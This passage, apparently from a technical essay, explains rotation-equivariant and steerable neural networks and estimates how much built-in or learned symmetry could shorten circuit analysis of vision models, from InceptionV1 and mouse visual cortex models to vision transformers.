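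The second layer receives four maps for each first-layer feature, so each of its filters needs four grids of weights per feature. To make a rotated copy of a filter, the program has to rotate each grid and move it to the next map.

Suppose that the first layer's four maps show curves that bulge up, right, down and left. A second-layer filter detects the upper right part of a circle. It has a weight of 1 on the "up" map just above its centre, a weight of 1 on the "right" map just to the right of its centre, and zeros elsewhere. Its four copies are:

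| Copy | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "up" map, above the centre | "right" map, right of the centre |
| 90° clockwise | "right" map, right of the centre | "down" map, below the centre |
| 180° | "down" map, below the centre | "left" map, left of the centre |
| 270° clockwise | "left" map, left of the centre | "up" map, above the centre |

If the picture contains the upper right part of a circle, and each matching first-layer response is 1, the four copies respond with (2, 1, 0, 1). Turning the picture 90 degrees clockwise changes the responses to (1, 2, 1, 0), the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

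Now suppose that the program rotated the grids but left them on their original maps. The second copy would look for an upward-bulging curve on the right and a right-bulging curve at the bottom. Those two curves do not belong to the same circle, and the copy's response to the turned picture would be 0. Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. One member of Olah's team recalls many conversations in 2012 in which people worked out on whiteboards how rotated and shifted features should interact, and got it wrong. Group convolution gives the correct arrangement for any group:

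F₂(x, r) = Σ_y Σ_s Σ_k F_k(y, s) ψ_k( R⁻ʳ(y − x), s − r ).

The orientation of the input map is s, and s − r is taken modulo 4. R⁻ʳ rotates the grids, and s − r moves them between maps. The weights therefore follow exactly the rule that InceptionV1's curve circuits follow approximately.

All later layers work like the second. ReLU preserves the symmetry because it treats each value separately, but the four copies must share one bias. At the end, a classifier can pool over the four orientations so its answer does not depend on how the picture is turned. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes this design for images of tissue. When the task is to outline regions, the pooled map turns with the picture.

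Dieleman and colleagues stop at four rotations, or eight transformations with flips, to avoid interpolation.

### Rotation by any angle

*Steerable filters* handle the angles in between. A filter is steerable if a weighted sum of a few fixed filters can produce it at any angle. For example, let a be the change in brightness from left to right, and b the change from bottom to top. The change in the direction θ is then

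a cos θ + b sin θ,

so two filters are enough for every direction.

Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, built a whole network from steerable filters of the form

W(r, φ) = R(r) e^(i(mφ + β)).

Here r and φ are the distance and angle from the filter's centre, and R is now a function of distance. The network learns R and the offset β, while the designer chooses the whole number m, called the rotation order. Each response is a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow. Rotating the image patch by θ rotates the arrow by mθ and leaves its length unchanged. The response is therefore invariant when m = 0, while the arrow turns with the image when m = 1 and by twice the angle when m = 2. The same harmonics describe a loop of curve features.

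To keep this behaviour through many layers, the network has to track the rotation orders. The orders add up from one layer to the next, and the network sums only responses with the same total order. Its version of ReLU changes an arrow's length but not its direction. Worrall and colleagues mostly used orders 0 and 1. They also had to blur the inputs to each layer slightly, because real images are made of pixels.

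A harmonic network uses one arrow to represent a pattern at every orientation, so it has no gaps between orientations. Worrall and colleagues argue that this makes its feature maps easier to interpret. An analyst could read the arrow's length as the pattern's strength and its direction as the pattern's angle, but would no longer have a separate neuron to study for each orientation.

### A network with 16 forced rotations

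To check their account of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues trained on ImageNet a network loosely based on it. They forced half of the network's neurons to come in sets of 16 copies, each rotated 22.5 degrees from the next, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In the mixed3b layer, the equivariant half learned counterparts of many of the large families of neurons the researchers had found in InceptionV1: detectors for curves, boundaries, divots and places where fur parts.

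The architecture guarantees that this network will contain rotated families, so the evidence is what those families detect, not that they exist. Sixteen copies of some unfamiliar pattern would have satisfied the constraint just as easily. If the researchers had misread InceptionV1, for example by grouping unrelated neurons because their pictures looked similar, there would have been little reason to expect a network with forced copies to learn the same groups. Olah and colleagues describe the result as a successful prediction and a check against fooling themselves, which they consider a constant risk in qualitative research.

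However, they did not try to tune the network, and they describe its accuracy as "abysmal", so its features may differ from those of an equivariant network that classifies photographs well. The result is also weaker evidence for later layers than for mixed3b, because features in later layers have to support the final classification more directly.

The researchers also matched the features by eye, and had named the original families themselves. They report that "many" large families had counterparts, but do not say how many did not. Curve detectors appear in many ordinary image networks, so finding them in one more was not very surprising. The less common families, such as divots and parting fur, make the prediction more impressive.

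A stricter test would use a network tuned to reach normal accuracy. The researchers would publish a list of expected families before training it, and people who had not seen the list would describe the features. The researchers could then use drawn curves to check whether the new curve detectors have the same tuning as those in InceptionV1. The two families of curve detectors can't match one for one, since one has 16 members and the other has ten.

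The experiment also gives an idea of how much work built-in symmetry could save. Suppose a layer has 480 neurons, as mixed3b does, and half of them form families of 16. The analyst then has to study 15 templates and 240 invariant neurons, a total of 255, or a little over half the original number. Olah and colleagues hope that the right architecture could make early vision ten times simpler. To achieve that with families of 16, about 96% of the neurons would have to belong to a family. They believe that the vast majority of features in early vision vary by rotation, hue or size, and families that combine these properties could be larger than 16.

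### Sorting neurons in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have used the same architecture to study the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. Researchers know of several dozen types of output cell in the mouse retina, but they do not know whether V1 neurons also fall into types according to what they compute. To find out, they need to recognise when two neurons perform the same computation at different places and angles.

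Convolution makes a network equivariant to translation, but an ordinary convolutional network still treats vertical and horizontal edge detectors as two separate features. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (Ecker, Sinz and colleagues, 2018) uses group convolution to treat them as one feature at different orientations.

Ecker and colleagues recorded 6,005 neurons in one mouse while it looked at 5,500 greyscale photographs from ImageNet. The mouse saw 5,400 of the photographs once, for training and tuning the model, and the other 100 twenty times each, for testing it. The model had three convolutional layers with 16 learned features each. Every feature came in eight rotated copies, 45 degrees apart, so each layer had 128 maps. The model used steerable filters to avoid errors at angles that do not fit the pixel grid.

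All the neurons shared these layers. For each neuron, the model also learned a *spatial mask*, which marks the part of the picture the neuron responds to, and a set of *feature weights*, which determine how much each feature at each orientation contributes to its response. A penalty kept most of these weights at zero.

Ecker and colleagues tested the model by correlating its predictions with each neuron's average response to the 100 repeated photographs. The mean correlation was 0.47. The best of four ordinary convolutional networks reached 0.42 with the same number of maps, and the equivariant model generally needed less training data. To check that the features also worked for neurons not used in training, they left out a fifth of the neurons, trained the shared layers on the rest, and then fitted only the masks and feature weights for the neurons they had left out. The correlation for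 these neurons was 0.46.

Sixteen features were therefore enough to predict about 6,000 neurons as well as earlier models had predicted much smaller groups. Most neurons used one to four of them, and for 63% of neurons, the strongest feature accounted for more than half of the total squared weight. When the researchers removed the penalty on feature weights, the correlation fell to 0.27. They took this as evidence that V1 neurons use few features. But a penalty can also help simply by keeping a model from fitting noise, which is a serious risk when most photographs appear only once.

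Ecker and colleagues then sorted the neurons into 16 groups by their strongest feature and generated the picture that most excited each neuron in the model. Within a group, the pictures showed similar patterns at different angles, as intended. Some groups had the striped Gabor patterns that textbooks describe. Many others had a bright or dark centre with a contrasting surround, often shaped like a crescent. The researchers showed only the clearest examples from each group. They say the division into 16 is partly arbitrary and does not mean that V1 has 16 types of neuron.

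### About 30 modes in seven mice

Several of the same researchers later studied more animals. In *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2023) recorded more than 45,000 neurons in seven mice and fitted one rotation-equivariant model to up to 2,000 neurons from each mouse. The model summarised each neuron's computation as a list of 128 numbers, which they call a bar code.

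Two neurons that perform the same computation at different angles have bar codes that differ by a cyclic shift, so the researchers aligned the codes before comparing them. In an invented example with two features and four orientations, neuron A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first feature and (0, 1, 0, 0) on the second. Neuron B has (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Shifting both of A's lists by one place gives B's, so the neurons perform the same computation a quarter turn apart. Neuron C has (0, 1, 0, 0) on both features. No shift turns A into C, because A combines the two features at right angles and C combines them at the same angle. Alignment removes a neuron's overall orientation but keeps the angles between its parts.

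The aligned codes formed a continuum with around 30 *modes*, regions where many neurons lie close together. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found no strong evidence for separate types.

They then used the model to run experiments that would take too long in a living animal. For example, they measured whether a neuron responds less when a striped pattern grows too large, whether it responds less when a second pattern crosses the first at right angles, and whether its response depends on which stripes are dark. The three properties were uncorrelated across groups of neurons, and every combination of them occurred, although theorists had suggested that the first two share a mechanism.

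These results describe the model, so the researchers also checked one of them in a mouse. They fitted a model to the responses of the mouse's neurons to photographs, then showed the same mouse striped patterns of different sizes. The correlation between the predicted and measured response curves was about 70% of an estimated ceiling set by noise in the recordings. That is similar to the model's accuracy on photographs, though the check covered only the effect of size.

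The number 30 needs more caution than the rest. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to cluster neuronal function* that no earlier attempt to group V1 neurons this way produced well-separated clusters. When researchers retrained a model from a different random start, many neurons were grouped with different neurons. Nellen and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the neurons' codes into clusters, which made the groups more consistent from run to run while predictions stayed about as accurate. Because the penalty directly rewards clustering, more consistent clusters are weaker evidence for natural types than better predictions would have been.

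### Weights, computing time and accuracy

The mouse studies used small networks, for which the amount of computation matters little. In larger networks, the amount of computation depends on what the designer keeps fixed. The table compares layers with three-by-three filters, each placed above a layer of the same design. A template is one learned filter before rotation.

| Design | Templates | Feature maps | Learned weights | Multiplications per position |
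|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 64 | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| 4 rotations, same number of maps | 16 | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| 4 rotations, same number of weights | 32 | 128 | 36,864 | 147,456 |
| 16 rotations, same number of weights | 16 | 256 | 36,864 | 589,824 |

An equivariant layer with four rotations needs a quarter of the weights of an ordinary layer with the same number of maps, and no extra computing. If the two layers have the same number of weights instead, using four rotations multiplies the computing by four, and using 16 multiplies it by 16. Cohen and Welling call the overhead negligible when comparing group convolution with an ordinary layer that has as many filters as all the rotated copies together.

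In their own tests, they kept the number of weights roughly constant. On CIFAR-10, adding quarter turns and flips to a 44-layer network reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When they also trained on shifted and mirrored photographs, the same change made a much smaller difference, reducing the error from 5.61% to 4.94%. Building in symmetry therefore does not have to make a network less accurate, although the 16-rotation model might suggest that it does. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra feature maps and computation.

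Researchers have disagreed about whether built-in symmetry is still worthwhile when data and computing power are plentiful. AlphaFold 3, a prominent model of protein structure, does not use it, although proteins have no preferred orientation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to three-dimensional rotations, reflections and shifts. They trained both on simulations of solid objects falling and colliding, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

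At every budget, the equivariant model's error was about half that of the ordinary one. The best error for a budget of C operations followed

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

The two exponents are equal within the margin of error, so the advantage does not clearly shrink or grow. With limited data the equivariant model had a larger advantage, but the ordinary model closed that gap when trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the data.

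A model with lower error after the same number of operations may not have lower error after the same training time. According to the first formula, an ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its error. But Brehmer and colleagues found that training times could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models that used the same number of operations, in part because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. At worst, this slowdown would cancel most of the benefit of equivariance, though better code could recover it. The study also covers only one task, and its largest training run used about a millionth of the computation used to train the largest language models of the time.

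*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) makes a stronger claim for equivariance. It acknowledges that equivariant operations are complex and require a lot of compute, but finds that equivariance matters more as models grow in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Both studies concern physical systems with exact symmetry, so they provide little evidence about how the comparison would turn out for photographs.

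### Photographs have a right way up

A classifier that pools over all four rotations at the end has to give an upside-down picture the same label as an upright one. This helps with tissue samples and galaxies. In most photographs, however, up and down differ, and a network can use the difference, for example to tell sky from water. An invariant network can't use it, whatever its training data. It also has to keep upside-down copies of its dog-head detectors, though these copies are rarely useful.

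Cohen and Welling's networks improved results on CIFAR-10 even though its objects usually appear upright, probably because early layers benefit from rotated copies of their filters even if later layers do not.

A designer can therefore build rotation equivariance into only part of the network. In a method described by Dieleman and colleagues, the network puts the maps for the different orientations side by side after some number of equivariant layers, instead of pooling them, and continues with ordinary layers that can treat "up" and "down" differently. Olah and colleagues suggest that the symmetries an ordinary network learns could guide the choice of which symmetries to build in at each stage. In InceptionV1, that would mean rotation and hue in early vision and horizontal flips in the middle layers. Their 16-rotation model was not a test of such a design.

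### Applying the results to ordinary networks

Most analysts want to understand an existing network, and training an equivariant one does not directly explain it. The two networks may have the same kinds of features but connect them differently. Built-in symmetry also removes irregularities that analysts need to know about to understand the ordinary network, such as uneven spacing, missing orientations and single neurons with unusual wiring. The 16-rotation model lets analysts compare features in one layer, but Olah and colleagues did not report comparing the circuits that compute them.

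An equivariant network can still provide hypotheses about an ordinary one. If it has a divot detector, an analyst could rotate that detector's template to the angle of each divot neuron in InceptionV1 and measure how well the rotated template predicts the neuron's responses to new images. A poor match would show where InceptionV1 departs from the equivariant network.

The mouse studies suggest a more direct approach. Ecker and colleagues trained an equivariant network to predict the visual cortex's responses, so they could measure how much of the activity the symmetric description captured. An analyst could do the same with a layer of InceptionV1, where the responses contain no noise and the supply of test images is unlimited. Like an equivariant sparse autoencoder, this would build the symmetry into the analyst's tool and leave the network under study unchanged. The prediction errors for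 each neuron would show which ones the shared templates fail to describe.

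## Carrying the method to larger models

Ecker and colleagues needed a special architecture to recognise when two cells in a mouse's brain do the same thing at different angles. Convolution already solves the same problem for positions, so analysts don't have to deal with copies of the same feature at different positions, as neuroscientists do. Olah and colleagues call this a key ingredient in making it plausible to understand InceptionV1 systematically.

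This reduction is larger in earlier layers. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, InceptionV1's first layer produces maps with 112 by 112 positions, mixed3b produces 28 by 28, and the last convolutional layers produce 7 by 7. Counting a separate cell for each position would give 12,544 copies of a first-layer detector, 784 of a curve detector in mixed3b, and 49 of a detector near the output. Other symmetries give much smaller reductions. Rotation reduces ten curve detectors to one template, and flips can at best halve a list of features.

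Whether equivariance helps circuit analysis scale therefore depends on how much translation equivariance still reduces the work in newer architectures, and on how much the other symmetries reduce it further.

### Position in vision transformers

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts the same photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and applies the same weights to each. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, explains that only the layers that process each patch separately are local and translation equivariant. The attention layers, which exchange information between patches, span the whole image. The network also adds a *position embedding* to each patch, a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's place. These embeddings start training with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches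 from data.

Without position embeddings, rearranging a vision transformer's patches would rearrange its responses in the same way, and shifting a picture by a whole patch is one such rearrangement. With the embeddings, this no longer holds in general. Suppose a feature computes ReLU(c + p), where c comes from the patch's content and p from its position. A patch with c = 0.5 then produces a response of 0.8 where p = 0.3, but 0.2 where p = −0.3. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) describes the vision transformer as lacking translation equivariance, although its shared weights still make it suitable for images.

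Shifts smaller than a patch cause a separate problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up well with the patch grid. The feature fails when the same corner is split across several patches. Convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem wherever they skip positions.

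In a vision transformer, an analyst still studies one set of weights and one dictionary of features instead of 196, so the method still saves most of the work. But the analyst can no longer assume that a feature behaves identically everywhere. Bruintjes and colleagues point out that a transformer has to learn position embeddings that are translation equivariant. Translation is therefore a learned symmetry and, like rotation, needs testing. The results so far are fairly reassuring for large shifts. DINOv2 outlined objects almost equally well before and after photographs were shifted with wrap-around at the edges.

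Position embeddings also add features that someone analyzing a convolutional network rarely has to consider. The residual replacement study found *position detectors*, which respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of the image. Together they cover the whole grid and look like a family of translated copies. They respond to the embeddings, so shifting the image does not move activity from one detector to the next. An analyst would have to shift the embeddings to test the family.

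### Counting templates across a network

The gain from further symmetries is easy to estimate. Suppose that a layer has N features and that a share p of them belongs to families of n members. The analyst has to study every feature outside the families and one template for each family, which makes

N(1 − p) + Np/n

things to study. The saving is the old number divided by the new one, or 1 / (1 − p + p/n).

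The percentages in these examples are hypothetical. If 80% of 1,000 features fall into families of ten, the analyst has 200 unrelated features and 80 templates to study, for a total of 280, which is a 3.6-fold reduction. Larger families would not help much, because the 200 unrelated features would still keep the reduction below fivefold. If only 20% of 1,000 features in a deep layer form mirrored pairs, the analyst has 800 unrelated features and 100 templates to study, for a total of 900.

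| Features in families | Family size | Left to study, out of 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 280 | 3.6-fold |
| 80% | 72 | 211 | 4.7-fold |
| 95% | 10 | 145 | 6.9-fold |
| 95% | 72 | 63 | 15.8-fold |
| 20% | 2 | 900 | 1.1-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 500 | 2-fold |

A family of 72 would be like a full set of colour-contrast detectors, one for each combination of 12 orientations and 6 hues. The last row shows the best case for a layer whose only symmetry is the flip.

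Olah and colleagues hope for a tenfold saving in early vision, which they say would move it from "possible with effort" to "easily achievable". By the formula, a tenfold saving requires more than 90% of the features to belong to families, however large the families are. They are describing a network with built-in symmetry, where the designer chooses the share of features that belong to families. In an ordinary network, training determines that share, and a few hundred irregular features in every thousand would make a tenfold saving impossible.

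Early vision is also a small part of the network, with 1,056 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. With the same invented shares, 80% in families of ten for early vision and 20% in pairs for everything else, the early neurons reduce to about 296 and the remaining 8,944 to about 8,050. The total is about 8,350, only a 1.2-fold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction in early vision would barely change the total, because the later layers would still contribute 8,050. Equivariance could therefore make the first few layers much easier to understand but make little difference to the network as a whole.

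Circuit analysts also have to read the connections between features, and how much work symmetry saves them depends on the features outside the families. For example, two layers of 1,000 features each are connected by a million kernels. If 80% of the features in each layer belong to rotated families of ten, 640,000 of these kernels connect one family member to another and reduce to 64,000 templates. Another 320,000 connect a family member to an outside feature, and the remaining 40,000 connect outside features to each other and don't reduce. If the outside features are all invariant to rotation, like circle detectors, the 320,000 reduce to 32,000, and the total falls to 136,000, a 7.4-fold saving. If the outside features are irregular, none of the 320,000 reduce, and the saving is only 2.4-fold. In that case, incomplete symmetry reduces the saving more for circuits than for lists of features.

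### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

The fullest test of whether InceptionV1's families reappear in transformers is the residual replacement study, published at NeurIPS in 2025. The study trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, CLIP (which learned from pictures paired with text), and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were common in early layers, while objects and other meaningful categories became more common later. This fits the expectation that families matter mostly in early layers, although a feature in the "line" category does not necessarily have rotated copies.

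The researchers describe the second layer's curve detectors, which together cover all angles, as a form of rotational equivariance. To plot the detectors' tuning curves, they drew a curve in every patch and kept each detector's highest response across patches at each angle. This shows which angles a detector responds to most strongly, but not whether it responds equally well in every patch.

The study then traced how one curve feature gets its input. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors together feed a more complex detector for the upper half of a curve. These steps resemble the circuits in InceptionV1, and the appendix gives similar examples for DINOv2 and CLIP. This is good evidence that the same kinds of families and circuits can form in a very different architecture.

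However, the researchers simplified the analysis without using one curve detector's circuit to work out the others. They followed the *residual stream*, the running record for each patch that every layer reads and adds to, and skipped the details of attention. They also averaged each feature over all patches and kept only the most important features in each layer. Computing only the total effect over all patches made the calculation about 200 times faster, a factor close to the number of patches.

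The circuits preserved much of the models' behaviour. The study measured *faithfulness* as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's score for the class in question, G is the full set of features, C is the circuit and ∅ is an empty circuit. Over 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes, faithfulness averaged 94% for the supervised transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP.

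Averaging over patches makes the circuits small but discards the spatial arrangement of the connections. The resulting graph can show that a line detector feeds a curve detector, but not where the line has to be, so an analyst can't use it to check whether the weights rotate with the features. The analyst can still test the simpler half of the rule, that the strength of a connection should depend only on the angle between the line and the curve. Because the method traces circuits on particular images, this test would require rotating the image along with the pair of features.

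### Features near the output

Other work on vision transformers has focused on later layers, where the accounting predicts little gain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries of 24,576 entries trained on layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP entry responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

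They tested such entries by changing them inside the network. When they suppressed an entry for blue feathers, CLIP's prediction for a photograph of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a sand entry in DINOv2 changed the labels of sandy patches to earth or water and barely affected the rest of the picture.

Stevens and colleagues did not look for families of transformed features, and they report none. The blue-feather entry would be a reasonable place to start. If the dictionary also has entries for red and yellow feathers, shifting a photograph's hue should move the activity from one entry to another. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding entries suitable for this kind of experiment still takes manual exploration, so a way to predict an entry's relatives would be useful even if the families were small.

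### Drawings in language models

Language models can also process pictures in the form of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Anthropic's Claude models process ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters, and SVG, which describes a drawing in code that gives each shape's position, size and colour. In dictionaries trained on a middle layer, they found features that responded to eyes in ASCII faces, SVG faces and written descriptions in several languages. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

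The eye features changed little when the colour or radius of a circle changed, which is a limited form of invariance. They depended much more on context and order. An SVG circle activated the eye feature only after the code had established a face. In a dog drawn by a person, the circle for the nose came before the eyes in the code, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved that line below the eyes. The model's features were therefore not invariant to reordering shapes that do not overlap, even though this leaves the drawing unchanged.

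The researchers also changed features while a model was drawing a face. Pushing a feature for saying "smile" in the negative direction turned a smile into a frown, with a straight mouth in between. A frown is roughly an upside-down smile, so one direction in the model's activations controlled two mirrored shapes. This resembles the Sobel-X filter, whose response changes sign after a half turn. But the experiment changed what the model drew, so it does not show how the model represents a face that somebody has flipped.

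Tarng and colleagues report no rotated or mirrored families. SVG would be unusually well suited to testing for them, because an analyst can transform the coordinates exactly. In a drawing 100 units wide, replacing every horizontal coordinate x with 100 − x gives the mirror image without interpolation. The analyst could keep the lines of code in the same order and check whether features for the left and right sides of an object exchange activity.

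### The missing demonstration

No published study appears to have used equivariance to shorten the circuit analysis of a large model. The transformer studies either found an equivariant family but did not use it this way, or did not report one.

The closest case involves a list of features rather than a circuit. In the revised version of their paper, *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) handled 90-degree rotations with a quarter as many dictionary entries as an ordinary dictionary with room for every orientation. They did not measure whether this saved people time. The method helped less in their vision transformer than in a convolutional network whose activations changed more under rotation and so had more repetition to remove. They did not trace connections between such features across layers or extend the method to larger or continuous symmetry groups, leaving both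 to future work.

With built-in symmetry, an analyst could know the families in advance. A quarter turn of a photograph moves the patches and also rotates the pixels inside each one, so sharing weights across patches is not enough to make a transformer equivariant to rotation. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) and Ông and Bökman's *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) describe transformers designed to handle rotations and reflections. Ông and Bökman also built a version with hexagonal patches, which suits turns of 60 degrees. Their preliminary results suggest that equivariance can improve accuracy for the same number of parameters. An analyst could use such a model to test how much known families simplify a transformer's circuits.

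### The cost of finding families

The template count omits the work of finding the families and checking their members. Suppose this work takes a tenth as long per feature as a full study. For a layer of 1,000 features, it adds the equivalent of 100 full studies. In the early layer, the total rises from 280 to 380, and the saving falls from 3.6-fold to 2.6-fold. In the deep layer, the total rises from 900 to 1,000, so the analyst saves no time.

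Some of this labour is unavoidable, because an analyst has to look at each feature at least briefly to know what the network represents. Automatic grouping, as in Gorton's group crosscoders, could reduce the rest. Experience with other networks also helps, since an analyst who knows that curve detectors formed in the second layer of one vision transformer has a good idea of where to look in another. These replies are strongest for early layers. In deep layers with few families, even a quick search may take more time than it saves.

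### Exceptions that matter

For some purposes, such as auditing, the exceptions that a template misses may be the most important part of a network. Auditors usually want to find unusual behaviour, and a summary of what features have in common is poorly suited to that.

The residual replacement study includes a valuable discovery that had nothing to do with symmetry. In the supervised transformer, the circuit for "freight car" relied on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti often appears on freight cars but does not make something a freight car. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while overall accuracy barely changed.

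A template can still make exceptions easier to see, because it predicts what each member should do. If nine curve detectors match their template and the tenth does not, the analyst knows to examine the tenth. This works only if the analyst compares every member with the template, so that comparison can't be skipped to save effort. Templates also don't help with features such as graffiti, which have no related features to compare.

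### Wider and deeper networks

A larger network may reuse features less, as the width experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues suggested for translation. For rotation, extra width could instead let a network learn more complete families, with detectors at orientations that InceptionV1 does not cover. Measuring rotated and mirrored families in models of several widths, trained on the same data, would help decide between these possibilities.

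Depth may be the more serious difficulty. In the residual replacement study, researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes and found that deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more entries, or more active entries at once, to reach the same accuracy. If the number of features grows in layers where few of them belong to families, the saving across the whole network shrinks, even if the early layers stay perfectly regular.

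### Concepts without a group

Many later features have no transformation that would generate related features. For example, no general image operation changes Brazil into Argentina. Some middle-layer features in vision transformers also lack such a transformation, including one for the narrow space between two objects. Even simple transformations can stop being useful once a label depends on what they change. The supervised transformer recognised a Granny Smith apple by combining features for green, for roundness and for that kind of apple. Shifting the hue would turn the apple red and make "Granny Smith" the wrong label, so treating all hues alike would not help the network at that point.

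Deep layers may have fewer copies of a feature because they have already merged them. The eye feature in Claude responds to drawings and to prose in several languages, and a feature in the middle of the supervised transformer responds to the foreheads of many different animals. In each case an analyst has one feature to study, although understanding how the network built it may still take a long time.

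Some abstract concepts also have an order that the method could use. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with weekdays suggests a group of seven shifts. An analyst could apply one by replacing every day named in a text with the next day. If the connections to later features shifted in the same way, one template could describe all seven days. The analyst would have to choose sentences carefully, since moving a meeting from Friday to Saturday changes more than the name of the day. Months and compass directions could work similarly, but analysts would need to find many more such cycles to noticeably reduce the work for a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries.
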